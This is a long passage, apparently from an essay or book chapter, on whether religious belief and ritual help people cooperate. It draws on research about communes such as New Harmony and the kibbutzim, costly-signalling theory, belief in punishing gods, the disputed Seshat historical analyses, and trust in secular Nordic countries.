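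Owen's son Robert Dale Owen later blamed open admission and equal rewards, which had attracted "lazy theorists" and a few swindlers along with sincere supporters. Another member, Josiah Warren, thought the mistake was trying to merge everyone's interests, and became a lifelong advocate of individual ownership. Both explanations count against Owen's plan more than against reason. His main evidence came from New Lanark, where he paid wages and could dismiss people, so it gave him little reason to think that strangers would work for one another without wages or the threat of dismissal. With so little evidence, a rational planner would have tried the idea on fifty people first.

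The previous owners, the Harmony Society, had managed much better. They were several hundred German Protestants who had followed their preacher, George Rapp, to America. They held their property in common, gave up sex and expected Christ to return soon. After selling the village to Owen, they moved to Pennsylvania and grew rich. The society lasted until 1905, but because it was celibate it depended on recruits, and by then only a few members remained.

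### How a demanding rule can hold a group together

The anthropologist William Irons has proposed that hardships such as giving up sex can help keep a community going. People who farm or defend themselves together face a collective-action problem like the soldiers', and a promise to contribute proves little, because someone who means to take without giving will promise too. Frank thought emotions could show who is sincere. Irons thinks religious practice can, because it is a costly signal, as public prayer seemed to be for the fathers in Bangladesh. If a newcomer fasts, prays daily and gives up alcohol, the others can infer that he is committed and spend less effort checking on him.

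This is *costly-signalling theory*, and biologists apply it to animals too. Sosis and Alcorta, in *Signaling, Solidarity, and the Sacred* (2003), mention gazelles that jump high in the air when a predator approaches. A gazelle in poor condition can't do this, so the predator learns which ones aren't worth chasing. The comparison with religion is imperfect, because people can pray without being sincere.

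Sosis (2003) discusses this difficulty in *Why Aren't We All Hutterites?* Hutterites are communal Christian farmers famous for their large families. They worship daily and do without radios, musical instruments, jewellery, tobacco and dancing. If people leave more descendants as Hutterites, unbelievers could put up with the rules and join. Sosis also reports that men on Utila, an island off Honduras, say they prefer to marry women who go to church regularly because such women are more likely to be faithful. But it is hard to see why churchgoing would be a greater burden for an unfaithful woman than for a faithful one.

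Suppose each worker in a commune produces goods worth 100 a year, which all members share equally, and counts the work as a burden of 40. Life outside is worth 50. If everybody works, each member is left with 60 and prefers to stay. A single member who doesn't work gets nearly 100. Once more than one member in ten doesn't work, shares fall below 90. The workers are then left with less than 50 and begin to leave, which lowers the shares further.

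The commune now requires two hours of prayer a day. If prayer is the same burden for everyone, the rule can't work, because the burden would have to be at least 50 to deter takers and no more than 10 to keep workers. The rule works only if prayer is less of a burden for workers than for takers.

| Person | Share of goods | Burden of work | Burden of prayer | Left over | Life outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
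| Believer who works | 100 | 40 | 5 | 55 | 50 |
| Unbeliever who only takes | 100 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Unbeliever who would work | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 50 |

The believer joins and the taker stays away. So does the honest unbeliever, whom the commune would have been glad to have.

Sosis thinks that the burdens differ because believers and unbelievers see the same ritual differently, and that ritual itself helps to produce belief. Psychologists have found that people who repeatedly act against their attitudes tend either to stop or to change the attitudes. An unbeliever who prays in public every day is therefore under pressure to stop praying or start believing. This may also explain why religions demand private prayer, which can't impress the neighbours but can maintain the belief that makes the public rituals bearable.

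Sosis and Alcorta allow for a second possibility, that believers feel the full burden but expect a larger reward, such as a pleasant afterlife. If the believer in the table counted prayer as a burden of 60 and expected a reward worth 55, she would still join. If there is no afterlife, she ends up with 0 and would have been better off outside, but the commune could still last for generations.

Clear-sighted people might do as well by paying an overseer to check the work and expel takers. If each member gave up 5 for this, the workers would be left with 55, as the believers are, and the commune could admit honest unbelievers. Ritual works better where checking is difficult. Diamonds are easy to pocket, and inspecting every trader would be slow, but Ultra-Orthodox Jewish traders in New York, who follow strict rules on food, dress and prayer, settle multimillion-dollar deals with a few words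 of Yiddish and a handshake.

The anthropologist Lee Cronk offers a rival to this theory. He points out that signals can manipulate the people who receive them, and that elites can use religion to control everyone else. Rapp's followers gave him their property and obedience, and an outsider would find it hard to tell devotion from manipulation by looking at the rules.

### Counting the communes

In 2000 Sosis compared the lifespans of 200 nineteenth-century American communes. The religious ones lasted about 25 years on average and the secular ones about six. Communes that followed Owen's ideas averaged barely two years.

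If a constant share of communes had broken up each year, these averages would imply annual rates of about 4 per cent for religious communes and 16 per cent for secular ones. At those rates, 67 per cent of religious communes and 18 per cent of secular ones would survive for ten years, and 45 and 3 per cent would survive for twenty. An older study of 143 communes, cited by Bader, Mencken and Parker in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (2006), found similar ten-year survival rates of 63 and 17 per cent.

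Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, then asked whether burdensome rules explained the difference. They collected the rules of 83 communes, 30 religious and 53 secular, including limits on food, dress, sex, private property and contact with outsiders. If such rules work by keeping out people who take without contributing, they should help a commune last longer whether or not its members believe in a god. The more demanding religious communes did last longer, but the demands made no difference to how long secular communes lasted.

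This is awkward for the simple theory, because nothing in the table's arithmetic depends on belief in a god. Sosis and Bressler suggest that the beliefs behind religious rules are more stable because nobody can check them. Suppose two communes forbid meat, one because God dislikes it and the other because it makes people quarrelsome. If people in both keep quarrelling, members of the second will see that their rule is pointless and resent it or drop it, but the quarrels give members of the first no reason to doubt that God dislikes meat.

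The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge explain the difference without appealing to signalling. Members of a secular commune can see whether they are getting the better life it promises, but members of a religious commune can't check its main promise, a reward after death. On this account, strict rules may be only a result of strong faith, since people who are sure of heaven will both accept more hardship and be slower to leave. The figures for the 83 communes can't distinguish this explanation from the signalling theory.

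Either way, a society that tests its rules seems to be at a disadvantage, because it will keep discovering that some of them don't do what people thought. But it could defend a demanding rule by arguing that the rule keeps out people who don't mean to contribute. Members could test that claim too, and it might turn out to be true. Probably few of the secular communes defended their rules this way.

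### What else the religious communes had

The Harmonists differed from Owen's settlers in much more than belief. They had known one another before they emigrated, they had enough farmers and craftsmen, and they accepted Rapp's authority. Other researchers have noticed that religious groups have an advantage in leadership, because they often agree on who is spiritually more advanced, while secular groups have to argue about who should lead. Comparing the average lifespans of religious and secular communes means attributing the effects of all these differences to religion.

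Bader and colleagues tried to separate these influences in modern American communes. They traced 454 communes from a 1995 directory to 2000, by which time 85 had disbanded. Of the religious communes, 86 per cent had survived, compared with 78 per cent of the others. Religion no longer had a statistically significant effect once the researchers accounted for size, age, land ownership, location, leadership, shared meals, shared income and joining fees. Larger and older communes did better, and those that owned their land had two and a half times the odds of surviving. Bader and colleagues concluded that earlier researchers had almost all been wrong about religion's effect.

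That conclusion is too strong. The religious communes' odds of surviving were about 1.8 times those of the others before the adjustment and still about 1.5 times as high afterwards. Missing data had cut the sample to 233, too few to tell whether a gap of that size was due to chance. Adjusting for age may also hide part of religion's effect, because communes of a longer-lasting type tend to be older. The directory left out Hutterite colonies and monasteries, which are among the most demanding and longest-lived religious communes. Religious communes in the sample also survived slightly better despite the handicap of being less likely to own their land. Still, the study shows that much of the apparent advantage could come from other factors.

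The results also depend on how researchers classify and count the communes. Bader and colleagues classed groups open to all faiths as non-religious, and had to put strict sects in the same category as loose Christian households. Counting New Harmony's two offshoots separately would turn one short-lived secular commune into three.

How long a commune lasts is also a poor measure of its success. The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter counted a commune as successful if it survived 25 years, and later researchers objected that this ignores why people joined and whether they got what they came for. A commune may last because its members are content, or because anyone who leaves forfeits everything they put in. Dancing Rabbit, an ecological village in Missouri, had existed for only 18 years in 2015, but by their own audit its members had met their goal of using about a tenth as much fuel and water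 as the average American.

### The kibbutz experiments

The clearest case of lasting secular communes is in Israel. The first *kibbutz*, a settlement whose members share property and income, dates from 1909. By 2003 there were about 270 kibbutzim, only 16 of them in the religious federation, with some 124,000 members in total. Members of the secular ones were often hostile to religion. But they shared a cause, building a Jewish state, and that state and its banks helped them when they got into debt. Most have since given up equal pay, but many had kept it for several generations.

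Ruffle and Sosis (2003), in *Does It Pay To Pray?*, used kibbutzim to test whether ritual makes people more cooperative. They matched seven religious kibbutzim with eleven secular ones of similar size, age, wealth and degree of sharing, and visited 558 members at home. Each member played one round of a game with an anonymous member of the same kibbutz. The pair shared an envelope of 100 shekels, then worth about $25, and each decided privately how much to request. If their requests totaled more than 100 shekels, both got nothing. Otherwise each kept the amount they had requested, and the researchers increased the remainder by half and split it equally between them.

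If one player takes 20 shekels and the other takes 60, the remaining 20 grows to 30, which they split equally, so they finish with 35 and 75. For each shekel a player leaves in the envelope, he loses a quarter of a shekel and the other player gains three-quarters. If both take nothing, each gets 75.

| Players | Average amount taken |
|---|---|
| Religious men who attend synagogue daily | 27.2 |
| Religious men who attend less often | 33.1 |
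| Religious women | 33.7 |
| Secular men | 30.1 |
| Secular women | 30.5 |
| City residents, in an earlier experiment | 35.6 |

Orthodox Judaism requires men, but not women, to pray in a group three times a day. The men who did so every day took the least in the game. Religious women who went to synagogue more often were no more cooperative. Secular men and women played alike, so the difference between religious men and women probably wasn't due to sex alone.

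The comparison with secular kibbutzim is much less impressive. Religious men as a whole took 29.9 shekels, almost exactly what secular men took. Ruffle and Sosis report a gap of about 11 shekels, but only after adjusting for factors such as what each player expected the other to take and how much of their life they had spent on the kibbutz. Their finding therefore depends on having chosen the right adjustments. Without adjustment, even the men who prayed daily took just three shekels less than secular men, less than a dollar.

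Ruffle and Sosis also accept that the experiment can't show that prayer causes cooperation, because cooperative men may be more willing to attend. They think a group would benefit from requiring ritual either way, since it would help screen out people who don't cooperate.

Some results suggest what a secular substitute might look like. Among secular members, each additional weekly meal in the communal dining hall was associated with taking about 0.3 shekels less. Communal dining requires no religious doctrine, but the association may partly reflect people who already like their neighbours choosing to eat with them more. Secular members who worked outside the kibbutz, and handed over salaries they could have kept, took about six shekels less than others. Giving up a salary is also a costly signal, and the money helps fund the kibbutz.

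On the religious kibbutzim, people who had spent more of their lives there took more, except for the men who went to synagogue every day. Ruffle and Sosis suggest that early enthusiasm fades and that daily ritual counteracts this. They found no such fading among the secular members, so people without ritual don't always lose enthusiasm.

### A painful ritual and a year of mourning

In the praying commune's table, believers could join because they felt a lighter burden or because they expected a larger reward. Researchers in Mauritius tested both possibilities in a much harsher ritual. During the Thaipusam Kavadi festival, Tamil Hindus fast and pray for ten days and then walk for hours to a temple, many with hooks or spikes through their skin. Some carry or pull decorated altars that weigh more than 50 kilograms.

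In *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius* (Kundtová Klocová, Kundt and colleagues, 2025), 369 Tamils and Christians looked at a photograph and imagined taking part in the activity it showed. About half saw someone performing the ritual, and the rest saw a hiker with a heavy pack.

About 77 per cent of Tamils thought the ritual would hurt little or not at all, compared with 41 per cent of Christians. Tamils may have understated the pain they expected, because their custom is for participants not to show pain. But 76 per cent of Tamils expected to spend over 4,000 rupees on the ritual, compared with 54 per cent of Christians. The largest consistent difference was in what people hoped to gain. Tamils more often expected the ritual to purify them, drive away evil spirits, cure illness and solve money troubles. The two groups gave similar answers about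 the hike.

Kundtová Klocová and colleagues conclude that the benefits believers expect do more than lighter burdens to keep the ritual going and outsiders away. Outsiders would gain only the trust of other Tamils, which isn't worth enduring the spikes. This fits the version of the example in which believers bear the full burden for a reward that may not exist. But unlike heaven, better health and more money can be checked in this life, so the ritual probably also persists because people credit a cure to whatever striking thing came before it, the same habit that keeps divination alive.

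One result went against the researchers' theory. If people accept harsher rituals to get larger rewards, they should think harsher participation brings more, but most people in both groups said it didn't. The participants also only imagined the ritual, and nobody measured whether they would have cooperated more afterwards.

In western Kenya, the Luhya people mourn for a year, with rites before, during and after the burial. Asatsa, Ringen and colleagues (2025), in *Mourning ritual participation, subjective well-being and prosocial behaviour among the Luhya people*, asked 261 people who had lost a relative in the past year which of 22 rites they had witnessed or joined, how well they felt, and how often they helped and sympathised with others. People who took a larger part in the rites described themselves as more helpful, by about 0.23 standard deviations for each standard deviation of participation.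 Roughly a third of this was associated with feeling better, although the link between the rites and well-being was weak enough that it might be zero.

The answers came from a single survey, and helpful people may go to more funerals anyway. It is also easier to say that one helps others than to leave shekels in an envelope. The interviews are more informative about how the rites might work. One man said the days after his father's death were lonely, but at night the neighbours sat round the fire with him and told stories that kept everyone laughing. An unbeliever could have had that comfort too. Another mourner's mother had died without forgiving her for an insult. She shook her dead mother's hand while her uncle asked the mother to forgive her and rest in peace, and her guilt disappeared. She might have found it harder to feel forgiven if she had been sure that her mother could not hear.

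Some of the rites hurt people. The Luhya bury a childless man with a thorn in his penis, and they keep the children of someone who died by suicide away from the funeral and forbid them to cry. A village that examined its mourning customs could drop these rites and keep the fire.

### Absurd beliefs as badges

Some writers think beliefs can signal loyalty, as fasting and piercing do. *The Social Roots of Irrationality* (2022), a Cardiff University blog post, argues that people depend heavily on the impression they make and that others judge them by what they believe, so they drift, without noticing, toward beliefs that show which side they are on. This would help explain why people cling to certain beliefs and look for excuses for them, which they rarely do with ordinary mistakes.

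An absurd belief is a better sign of loyalty than a sensible one. Suppose that 10 of every 100 strangers who come to a village are loyal to it and will say whatever its members say. If the members say that wells need cleaning, 95 per cent of the other strangers will agree, so a stranger who agrees has only about a one in ten chance of being loyal. If the members say that a white eel guards the well, and only 2 per cent of the others agree, the chance rises to 85 per cent.

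The trick fails once the others learn about the eel, because they can easily repeat the claim. It keeps working only if people suffer for professing the belief, for example by being ridiculed or losing customers in the next town. They suffer for what they say, so a loyal villager who privately doubts the eel sends the same signal as one who believes in it. The signal therefore depends more on professing the belief than on holding it, although people who really believe may find it easier to keep professing it for years.

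Beliefs also guide what people do, and someone who trusts the eel may stop cleaning the well. The blog post makes the more hopeful point that people can change social rewards that produce bad beliefs. Scientists, for instance, can gain respect by finding a colleague's mistake. A village that still wanted a badge of membership could use a tattoo, which is harder to fake than a stated belief and requires no belief about the well.

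## Punishing gods, large societies and secular states

A tattoo can serve as a badge in a village, where people see one another every day, but in a city most dealings are between strangers, and a trader who cheats a customer may never meet him again. Cities and empires existed for thousands of years before modern police forces, so something else must have kept enough people honest, and one explanation is that they believed a god was watching.

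### The eye in the sky

The psychologist Ara Norenzayan set out this explanation in *Big Gods* (2013), and McKay and Whitehouse summarise it in *Religion and Morality* (2015). In a small group everyone knows everyone, so people soon find out who cheats, but in a large society a cheat can hide among strangers. In his account, belief in a god who sees everything and punishes bad behaviour acts as an "eye in the sky", so groups with such gods had fewer cheats, prospered, and spread their beliefs as they grew.

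The political scientist Dominic Johnson thinks belief in a punishing god also helps the individual believer. People gossip, so wrongdoing is discovered more often than the wrongdoer expects, and someone who fears a god will stay out of trouble with the neighbours. But a person who correctly judged the risk of being caught would gain nothing from exaggerating it.

Belief in a punishing god could still deter cheating where the real risk of being caught is small. Suppose a trader can gain 20 by selling a stranger bad grain, with a one in a hundred chance of being found out and losing customers worth 500. Her expected loss is 5, so if she cares only about herself, she cheats. Now suppose she hears of a god whose punishment would be as bad for her as losing 1,000. She stays honest if she thinks there is more than a 1.5 per cent chance that he exists and will punish her. If she believes only what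 the evidence supports, she may put the chance lower and go on cheating.

But an inspector who raised the chance of discovery above 4 per cent would also keep the trader honest, whatever she believed. The village would have to pay the inspector and make sure he didn't take bribes, which may explain why belief in a punishing god appealed to societies with few officials. If the trader minded making her customers ill, she might be honest without a god or an inspector.

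### Beliefs as by-products

Other scholars doubt that belief in gods spread because it was useful. The anthropologists Pascal Boyer and Scott Atran argued in the early 2000s that it is a by-product of ordinary habits of mind. People are quick to suspect that someone is behind an unexplained noise or an illness. They spend much of their time guessing what others know and want, so they can easily imagine a mind without a body. They also remember ideas that break one or two expectations, such as a person who walks through walls, better than ideas that are wholly ordinary or bizarre. On this view, people in societies of every size would come to believe in spirits that know what they have done, whether or not the belief made them more honest.

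Efferson and colleagues' experiment, which failed to trigger a bias toward seeing hidden agents, is a small point against this theory. The economist Paul Seabright supports part of the theory with a different argument. Many researchers reason that beliefs so contrary to the evidence must have brought some large benefit to make up for the handicap they imposed. In *On the origins of enchantment*, Seabright (2019) argues that the handicap was small. Someone who thinks thunder is the anger of the gods stays indoors, which is the best thing to do anyway. Before anyone understood sleep, it was reasonable to think that a dreamer's spirit left the body. Whether natural selection favors a belief depends on the alternatives people actually have, and foragers did not have modern neuroscience.

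Seabright also thinks that people usually join a religion first and come to believe its claims afterwards. In 325 the Council of Nicaea decided whether God the Father had "begotten" the Son. Seabright doubts that more than a handful of those present could have explained the question, but they all knew which side their allies were on. The Greek word for a creed, *symbolon*, originally meant an object broken in two so that its holders could prove who they were by matching the halves. He says that even shamans' followers could take part in the rituals without believing much.

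The argument explains how harmless errors could last without being useful, though they might have been useful. It works less well for beliefs that change what people do, such as belief in witches or trust in healers that keeps sick people away from hospital. Seabright accepts that such beliefs became more harmful in rich, unequal societies, where rulers and priests could profit from them.

He also has a rival explanation for the honesty of large societies. They were hierarchical, and farm work is easy to supervise, so overseers could watch the workers. Rulers could also frighten people with public human sacrifices, since even spectators who did not believe in the god could fear being next. This explanation is plausible for field labourers but less convincing for a sale between two travelling merchants, which no overseer would see. Norenzayan's theory is strongest in that case.

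If Seabright is right that membership comes before belief, a clear-sighted person could often have joined a religion, sung the hymns and enjoyed the company without believing. They would miss only whatever benefits depend on fearing the god, which researchers have tried to measure using money.

### Thirty coins and a die

In the main experiment, a player sits alone with 30 coins and two cups, one for the player and one for a stranger in a distant village who shares the player's religion. For each coin, the player silently picks a cup and rolls a die with two colours. The coin goes into the chosen cup if one colour comes up and into the other cup if not. An honest player will put about 15 coins in each.

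Cheating is easy, because the player can claim to have picked the other cup all along. Nobody can identify an individual cheater, because even an honest player puts 12 coins or fewer in the stranger's cup nearly one time in five. But if a hundred players average 12, many of them must have cheated.

In *Moralistic gods, supernatural punishment and the expansion of human sociality* (2016), Purzycki and colleagues reported results from 591 people in eight societies. The more people thought their god knew about and punished bad behaviour, the more coins they gave to distant strangers of the same religion. Belief that the god rewarded people did not explain the result. According to a University of British Columbia notice, *Benjamin Grant Purzycki & CERC in Nature*, Johnson called this "the most explicit evidence yet" that fear of supernatural punishment had increased cooperation.

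The team then extended the work to 2,228 people in 15 societies, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, herders in Kenya and Hindus in Mauritius (Lang, Purzycki and colleagues, 2019, *Moralizing gods, impartiality, and religious parochialism across 15 societies*). They added a second game, in which the player divides ten coins between two cups as he likes. At each site they picked a god who cared how people treat one another, and asked four yes-or-no questions about whether he watches and punishes. The table compares people who answered yes to all four with people who answered no to all four.

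| Who might get the coins | Die game: change in the odds that a coin goes to the second person | Sharing game: extra coins out of ten for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| The player, or a distant fellow believer | +26% | +1.25 |
| A local fellow believer, or a distant one | +22% | +0.89 |
| The player, or someone of another religion | +8%, could be zero | +1.23, depends on the analysis |
| A distant fellow believer, or someone of another religion | –10%, could be zero | –0.33, could be zero |

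These effects are modest. In the die game, a player who would otherwise have given a distant fellow believer 13 coins would give about 14.7, which is almost fair. Players' attitudes to the local police did not reliably affect how they played. Fear of a god seems to make people treat distant members of the same faith more fairly, but the results for outsiders are unclear. Christians who believed in a strict god tended to give outsiders more, while people at the other sites tended to give them less.

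People who believe in strict gods may also differ in ways the researchers didn't measure, such as having strict parents. To test for cause, Lang and colleagues reminded some players of the punishing god, for example by having them play in a temple or on a cloth printed with religious images. These players gave distant fellow believers no more than players without a reminder did. Lang and colleagues suggest that players without a reminder were already dividing the coins almost equally, and that the religious labels on the cups may have reminded everyone. Either could be true, but the evidence for the causal claim is still mainly a correlation.

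Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues (2023), in *Gods are watching and so what?*, used the same project's data to ask whether people's fairness depends on what their god cares about. Players had listed, in their own words, what made their god angry. Those who listed only moral offences, such as hurting people, were not reliably fairer than those who listed none. If fear of gods makes people fairer, the thought of being watched and punished may matter more than any particular moral teaching. Bendixen and colleagues also consider that coins and cups may be too artificial to bring a god to mind. They cite a study among the Ik of Uganda, where reminders of supernatural punishment led people to give more to a needy neighbour, and another cross-community study that found no clear link between such beliefs and donations.

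Belief in a forgiving god may even have the opposite effect. *Divergent Effects of Beliefs in Heaven and Hell on National Crime Rates* describes an experiment in which students who believed in an angry, punishing God were the least likely to cheat on an academic task, while those who believed in a forgiving one cheated more. Across countries, crime is lower where more people believe in hell and higher where more believe in heaven. Countries differ in so many other ways that this proves little about cause. Still, the findings suggest that a society that lost its faith would lose a deterrent only if its people had believed in a punishing god.

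### Blanks in the historical record

If belief in watchful gods allowed societies to grow, it should have appeared before the growth. Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2019) reported in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* that it appeared afterwards. They used Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological records, to study 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years, and combined 51 measures, such as population and levels of government, into one score for social complexity. They counted a society as having moralising gods if its people believed in a high god who enforced morality, or in some other supernatural punishment, such as karma, for unfairness, disloyalty or failing to return favours.

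Twelve regions had enough data from before and after belief in moralising gods appeared. On average, social complexity rose more than five times as fast before the belief appeared as after. In ten of the twelve regions, the belief appeared within a century of the society passing a complexity score that corresponds to about a million people. Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that moralising gods did not build large societies, though they might have helped hold together empires of many peoples. Regular rituals led by religious authorities appeared an average of 1,100 years before moralising gods, and the team thought these rituals might have given large populations a common identity.

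The problem was how the 2019 team treated missing data. Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, found that in 490 of the 801 observations (61 per cent), it was unknown whether people believed in moralising gods. The 2019 team had counted all of these as absence of the belief, without saying so in the article. Across the twelve regions, only one observation from before moralising gods first appeared actually recorded them as absent.

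Historians generally need written records to learn what people believed about morality, and writing tends to come with large states. In Hawaii, people probably believed in spirits that punished wrongdoing long before Europeans came, but moralising gods appear there in the databank only when Europeans arrive and write the beliefs down. If historians treat a lack of earlier records as evidence that people didn't hold such beliefs, moralising gods will seem to arrive late almost everywhere.

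Beheim and colleagues repeated the analysis with three standard ways of handling missing data, and found that moralising gods probably appeared about a thousand years before the first record of them, in much smaller societies. Moving each first appearance back by just a century reversed the 2019 result. They also objected that when an empire took over a region, the databank assigned the region the empire's population. The Deccan in India therefore went from a few thousand people to many millions within a hundred years, just before its moralising gods appeared. In the six regions where neither conquerors nor missionaries brought the gods, complexity grew at about the same rate before and after the gods appeared. For those regions, Beheim and colleagues had to move the first appearance back by 300 years to place it before the rise in complexity.

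The critics were not neutral, since they included Norenzayan, Purzycki and Henrich, but anyone could check their main point in the data. Whitehouse's team retracted the article in 2021, after its own reanalysis had weakened the article's conclusions (Retraction Watch, 2021).

The team stood by its claim. In *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, one of its members replied that Beheim and colleagues had mishandled cases in which moralising gods are known to have spread from societies that were already complex. If Buddhism reached a region from an empire, it makes little sense to guess that the region had it centuries earlier. This is a fair objection to moving every date back, but it doesn't show what people there believed before the new religion came.

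Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues then published a corrected study, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (2022), using an enlarged databank and new statistical methods. They again found that the largest increases in social complexity came before moralising gods. In a companion study, *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions* (2022), Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that warfare between groups, supported by plentiful resources, had driven both. On this account, large societies and moralising gods occur together because they share causes, and neither produced the other.

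Bendixen and colleagues question the premise of the dispute, citing many anthropological studies that found people in small societies commonly believe spirits punish wrongdoing. If they are right, moralising gods were never special to large societies, and the databank mostly records when somebody wrote about them. This fits the by-product theory well.

A larger databank can help with societies that left some evidence of their beliefs, but others left none, so the question of timing may never be settled. Even from a clear answer, we would learn little about life without religion, because people in all 30 regions of the 2019 study performed rituals to please supernatural beings. Some large societies may have managed without gods who cared about honesty, but the databank contains no example of a large society without gods or spirits.

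### Northern Europe

The closest examples of large societies without religion are quite recent. In a 2010 European Commission survey, 18 per cent of Swedes, 22 per cent of Norwegians and 28 per cent of Danes said they believed there was a God. If people needed to believe in a watching god to treat strangers fairly, we would expect unfair treatment to be common in these countries.

Denmark, Norway and Sweden are among the most trusting countries in the world. In the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, conducted between 2017 and 2022, about 74 per cent of Danes, 72 per cent of Norwegians and 63 per cent of Swedes said that most people can be trusted, compared with about 37 per cent of Americans. All three countries have roughly one killing or fewer per 100,000 people each year, while the United States had more than five in 2023, though Sweden has a serious problem with gang shootings.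 In the 2025 *World Happiness Report*, which ranks countries by how people rate their own lives, Finland, Denmark, Iceland and Sweden took the first four places and the United States came twenty-fourth.

Lack of belief does not bring these advantages by itself. An even smaller share of Czechs than of Swedes said they believed in God in 2010, yet well under half of Czechs say most people can be trusted. But the Nordic figures show that millions of strangers can deal honestly with one another when most expect no punishment from God.

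Individual unbelievers don't seem to be less moral, either. *The amoral atheist?* reports two American surveys in which unbelievers were no more amoral than believers. They did care less about the values psychologists call "binding", such as loyalty to the group and respect for authority. Soldiers in a collapsing army might need those values most, though saying that loyalty matters less is very different from deserting. *Intuitive moral bias favors the religiously faithful* describes experiments in which people, especially religious ones, nevertheless tended to assume that a very helpful person believed in God. An unbeliever among believers may therefore have to work harder to win their trust, a handicap that should shrink where unbelief is normal.

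### Security first

The political scientists Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart argue that religion helps people cope with danger and uncertainty, so belief declines as life becomes safer. If so, the Nordic countries may have become secular because they were already secure, and a poor or threatened society might not do as well without religion.

*The longitudinal associations of material security and belief in God* (Lang, Palíšek and Chvaja, 2026) reviews evidence linking material insecurity to religion. Countries with more income inequality are more religious, and richer countries are less so. People who have lived through earthquakes or war often become more religious. When prices soared in Indonesia, the people who suffered most were more likely to join communal study of the Koran. Across 26 European countries, adults whose parents had been out of work when they were 14 were somewhat more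 religious. Most of these findings compare different people at one point in time, so they can't show that a person became secure before losing belief.

Lang, who had also led the coin experiments, and his colleagues therefore used a survey that followed young Americans over time. It began in 2002 with 3,370 people aged 13 to 17, who were last questioned at 23 to 28. The researchers kept those from Christian backgrounds who had not rejected belief in God at the start, and measured security by their parents' income. Among those from the least secure homes, 5 per cent later said they did not believe in God, compared with 11 per cent of those from the most secure.

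The difference shrank by about a third but remained after adjusting for factors such as schooling, ethnicity and how often the parents worshipped. Lang and colleagues call it small, and income is a crude measure of how safe a teenager feels. Security probably contributes to the decline of religion, but it can't be the only cause. In the United States as a whole, the share of people who said they did not believe in God rose from 4 per cent in 1990 to about 23 per cent in 2017. A 6-point gap between richer and poorer homes explains little of that rise.

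The argument from security can also be read in two ways. People in danger may be better off with religion than without it, or they may only be frightened and looking for comfort wherever they can find it, as fishermen did with their spells. The return to religion after a disaster fits both readings. To tell them apart, researchers would have to compare how well believers and unbelievers recovered.

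### What churchgoing adds

People who attend religious services tend to be healthier and happier than people who don't. Attendance may cause the difference, in which case secular societies might be missing something, or healthy, happy people may find it easier to attend. Bulbulia, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance*, tried to separate these explanations in New Zealand, another largely secular country. They followed people in a national survey from 2018 to 2023 and measured 24 aspects of well-being, adjusting for 62 characteristics such as age, personality and earlier health.

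They first wanted to know what would happen if everyone who did not attend began to do so. They couldn't tell from the data, because only 2 or 3 per cent of non-attenders start attending at least monthly in any year. Instead, they asked what would happen if each of the 38,477 people who were not attending at the start became only a fifth as likely to stay away. A 97 per cent chance of staying away would fall to about 19 per cent, so most people would still start attending.

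| Outcome | Estimated change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Sexual satisfaction | +0.086 |
| Sense of meaning and purpose | +0.085 |
| Forgiveness | +0.075 |
| General health, by their own account | +0.061 |
| Satisfaction with one's body | +0.058 |
| Anxiety, depression, fatigue, sleep, drinking | No reliable change |
| Sense of belonging, support from others | No reliable change |

The gains are small. An increase of 0.085 would move someone from the 50th percentile to a little above the 53rd. When the researchers estimated the effect of all current churchgoers stopping, only sexual satisfaction fell reliably, by 0.036. An extra hour a week of ordinary socialising produced no reliable gains, so the effect may not come from company alone.

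Churchgoing may not have caused some of these gains. The researchers calculated that a fairly weak hidden influence on both churchgoing and well-being could account for even the strongest results. For example, someone who has begun to look for a purpose in life might both start going to church and soon report having found one.

Bulbulia and colleagues read the pattern as a sign that religion mainly helps people cooperate, since forgiveness repairs quarrels, a shared purpose makes partners predictable, and couples have to work together. They admit much of this is speculative. Attendance had no reliable effect on people's sense of belonging or support, although a cooperative community might be expected to strengthen both. They suggest these benefits may have faded in a safe country where neighbours seldom depend on one another.

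If the estimates are right, people in a secular country lose a little by not going to religious services. Churches are not the only possible source of meaning and forgiveness, but the one secular activity tested in the New Zealand study did not provide them as well.

### What the secular states inherited

The success of the Nordic countries encourages defenders of a life without non-rational belief, but these countries are far from governed by reason. Their people grew up with laws, schools and habits that believers created over centuries. About half of Swedes and seven in ten Danes still belong to their national churches, though most of them do not believe in the God those churches teach. A critic can say that these countries inherited their honesty from religious generations and will lose it as the memory of religion fades.

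So far it has not. In Denmark, the share of people who say most others can be trusted rose from about half around 1980 to about three-quarters in the late 2000s, when few Danes went to church regularly. Forty years is short compared with the centuries Kidd had in mind, and birth rates in these countries, as in most rich ones, are below replacement. Still, anyone who thinks trust depends on religious belief has to explain why trust grew in Denmark.

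Strong institutions are the most likely explanation. Danes can expect the courts to be fair, officials to refuse bribes, and the state to look after them if they fall ill or lose their jobs. The trader would have a good chance of being caught if she sold bad grain, and she would not be desperate for the extra 20. But these institutions also depend on trust, because people pay high taxes more willingly when they think their neighbours are paying too. Nobody has shown that a society could build such institutions from nothing without religion, and the Nordic countries built theirs on foundations laid by Christian kingdoms.

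The citizens of the Nordic countries are not purely rational either. In the 2010 survey, 45 per cent of Swedes said they believed in some sort of spirit or life force but not in God, while 34 per cent believed in neither. Swedes also love their country, celebrate Midsummer and have feelings about fairness that few could defend in an argument. The Nordic countries therefore provide evidence about what happens when people stop fearing God, but much less about what would happen if they gave up every belief and custom they couldn't justify.
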